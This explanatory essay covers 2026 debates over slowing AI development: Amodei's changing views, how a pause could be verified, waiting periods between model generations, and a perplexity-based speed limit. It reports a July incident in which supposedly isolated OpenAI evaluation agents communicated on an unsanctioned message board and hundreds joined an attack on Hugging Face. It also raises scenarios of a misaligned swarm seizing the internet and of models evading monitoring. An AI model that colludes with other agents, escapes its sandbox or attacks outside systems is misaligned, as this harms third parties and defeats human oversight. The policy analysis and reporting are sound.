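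Anthropic's automation figures could give an earlier warning. Between February and August 2026, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. If we use 1% for February, the odds of Claude leading a given piece of work rose about 35-fold in six months. If the odds kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead 95% of the work by about March 2027. Two data points cannot establish a trend, and leading the work is not full autonomy. But if the share were still close to 30% at the end of 2027, an early decision would look much less likely.

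A company could get better evidence by leaving a few research projects entirely to AI for a month, giving similar projects to teams of people and AI, and having outside experts compare the results without knowing which were which. If the AI-only projects achieved at least 75% as much as the others, that would be close to Cotra's standard for the work they covered. If they achieved almost nothing, there would be little reason to expect a decision soon.

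Kaplan could also be right about the technology but wrong to expect a clear decision. By 2030, AI might be training its successors at several companies, with nobody able to say when anyone agreed to it. A public rule on which steps require human approval, adopted before AI can do those steps alone, would make this less likely.

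## Anthropic's leaders on slowing AI development

A company that keeps people in charge of its training runs will probably move more slowly than a rival that doesn't. In January 2026 Amodei thought this disadvantage made a global slowdown impossible, but by September he was calling on the industry to slow down.

### Why Amodei rejected a slowdown in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned in three steps.

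1. Powerful AI needs little more than data and raw computation, so if one company does not build it, others will.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".
3. AI has so much economic and military value that nobody could persuade those countries to stop, and there is no way to force them.

He thought AI development could be slowed only slightly, if democracies denied authoritarian countries advanced chips and then used some of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

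The third step is the weakest. Readers objected that a global slowdown would be unprecedented, but so would a country of geniuses in a datacenter, which Amodei was willing to forecast. Mowshowitz complained that Amodei was narrowing the range of actions people would consider.

### What a credible pause would require

Five months later, in Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark treated the same difficulty as a problem to work on. They wrote that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, and that they expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was unlikely to have to act on this soon, because nobody had yet built a system for verifying a pause.

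Under the agreement they describe, several well-resourced companies in several countries would stop under the same conditions, and each could check that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

A trigger could be a test result, an incident or a measure of how much AI research AI does by itself. Someone has to decide whether developers have reached it, and a company with a lot to lose by stopping has a reason to decide that they haven't. Even an honest judge may find it hard to tell. In August 2026, Anthropic could not tell from its private data whether it had doubled its pace of progress, and a trigger might depend on that sort of question.

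Verification is harder still. Favaro and Clark note that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, partly because the things they require have many other uses. A silo has only one purpose, and a satellite can photograph its construction. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. If a chip again performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a company with a million such chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months using only 5% of them.

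How reliably the parties must detect cheating depends on what a cheat stands to win. Suppose a developer gains *G* by continuing in secret, loses *L* if the others find out, and has a probability *q* of getting caught. Cheating pays unless

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Favaro and Clark call the incentive to break a pause enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. If cheating undetected would gain a party three times what it would lose by being caught, the others need a better than 75% chance of catching it to deter it.

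They cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement about a dangerous technology. But such arrangements took decades to build, and they write that with AI "we don't have that long".

A single company could pause immediately without any of this. Favaro and Clark think that would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in front without creating the wider public deliberation they consider missing. josefely (2026) also argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that slowing down alone doesn't work, and surveys methods the two countries could use to check on each other.

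### Why Amodei called for a slowdown in September

On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons.

The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He fears that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and thinks companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his claim about the pace, although in METR's data the faster trend began in late 2025.

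His second reason is a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

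He also thinks extra time has become more useful. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive people in any significant way or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in such ways, so researchers can learn from them. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

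None of these reasons concerns authoritarian countries. Amodei no longer assumes that work on safety can keep up while companies develop AI at full speed. He still opposes stopping altogether, and in November he again called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, calls the September essay a reversal, but Amodei only reversed his position on slowing development.

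The old premise still limits how much time a slowdown can gain. Suppose the democracies are nine months ahead and halve their pace while everyone else continues at full speed. Their lead disappears after 18 months, by which time they have gained nine months. In general, a leader that slows down alone gains at most as much time as its lead. Amodei wants a year or two, which requires either a lead that long or something that slows the followers too. He therefore supports export controls on chips as well as talks with China.

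Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international deal. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, going as slowly as possible without losing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to align very capable AI, and neither has strong evidence.

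### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

The September plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
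- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outsiders watch, and had not yet promised to slow down. Other leaders reacted warmly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the company was considering slowing down.

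Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November sequel partly answers this objection by proposing a law that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block a dangerous model's training, internal use or release.

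He also proposes slowing AI that builds AI by making companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. In the earlier example, where the first successor takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long, ten generations fit into 24 months. A 90-day wait between generations would stretch that to about 51 months, and a 14-day wait to about 28. The wait matters most when AI improves fastest. The real delay would be smaller, since companies could keep using the older model during the wait. They might also try to avoid the rule by making many small upgrades.

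Anthropic adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers an attacker would need to copy it (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Over 100 employees were also moving to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

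Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", but Lifland's model suggests it is not. The table gives his median estimates of the delay to two milestones: AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. All the estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
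| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so most of the progress still happens. The figures for the waiting periods are generous because they are based on the assumption that the waits apply to every small improvement in a model. A delay can be expensive for Anthropic's business even if it hardly slows AI.

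### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the day Amodei published his sequel. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

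Such an agreement needs something everyone can measure. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He argues that most other methods of improving AI only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so pretraining is the process to track.

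Perplexity also has practical advantages as a measure. Models eventually get nearly everything right on a benchmark, whereas loss, the quantity behind perplexity, has remained useful. A limit on computing power would miss improvements in algorithms, which lower a model's perplexity without adding compute. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity for this reason, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right measure.

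Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties.

- **Comparing companies.** Models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If one model splits a passage into 250 pieces with an average loss of 2.0, its total loss is 500. Another that splits it into 200 larger pieces with a loss of 2.4 totals 480. The second predicts the passage better, although its perplexity per piece is 11.0 and the first model's is 7.4.
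- **An unknown floor.** Some of what people write is unpredictable, so loss cannot fall to zero. If the lowest possible loss is 1.4, going from 1.8 to 1.7 removes a quarter of the avoidable error. If it is 1.6, the same improvement removes half.
- **No direct link to dangers.** A perplexity figure doesn't show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.
- **Later training.** Models also improve after pretraining.

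Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same texts. They are also not very worried about the floor or the missing link to dangers, because these mainly affect when to impose a limit, and all three believe AI should slow down now. Later training is a bigger problem, and it was Kaplan's first objection.

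### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the drawbacks in detail.

The first drawback is that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a wider gap, with GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149 despite roughly equal losses.

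Second, a developer could make its model's loss look worse while leaving the model's abilities almost unchanged. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some real text a probability of zero. More subtly, a developer could train a model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless symbol at every step and then filter the symbol out, which would raise its measured perplexity by 11% without making it less capable. Auditors who could inspect the training data and code would probably notice such crude tricks, but they might struggle to tell an unusual training method from cheating.

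Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He compared open-weight models (which anyone can download) that had the same perplexity but different release dates. Their capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds at leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace, so a year's progress would take up to 23 months. Ivanov doubts that his result would transfer exactly. Companies that could no longer improve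 pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues warn that someone might leak or steal these methods, or that a company might use them all at once when the limit ended. They would also limit research on pretraining algorithms. They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. Pachocki doesn't name a third party, so one of the questions Favaro and Clark raised in June remains open.

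Kaplan's objections show that perplexity cannot serve as the only limit, but they are weak reasons to reject it as one of several. Pachocki had already asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry him, but harder to measure. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic estimating the research speedup and still could not rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3.

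### Whether Anthropic acts on its warnings

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models, alone if necessary, if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Favaro and Clark see unilateral pauses similarly, and this is a reasonable view of what one company can achieve. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it still applies when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the race was speeding up.

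In an 18 November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. A group this broad may agree that Anthropic is inconsistent without agreeing on what it should do.

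Amodei's defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can show that responsible practices are possible and push others to copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

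Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into races for both safety and superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate. He also notes that, as Amodei concedes, a company can influence others from second place. Anthropic's warnings about the race are consistent with its taking part if it does more to make its rivals safer than to speed them up. Amodei gives examples of Anthropic making its rivals safer, but nobody has measured either effect.

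Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, it announced the delay to its next model. Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay, which leaves open whether staff concerns played a part.

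Other critics see the warnings as good for business. Quartz described the January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that he was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The delay to the next model was short, but it is hard to explain as advertising.

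Amodei's policy positions fit less well with the suspicion that Anthropic wants favourable regulation. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter safety rules in most areas, and says that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points. However, large companies could still afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones.

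Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say what evidence would convince the company, which would make the decision itself. Favaro and Clark had written in June that a credible pause needs both a trigger and an adjudicator.
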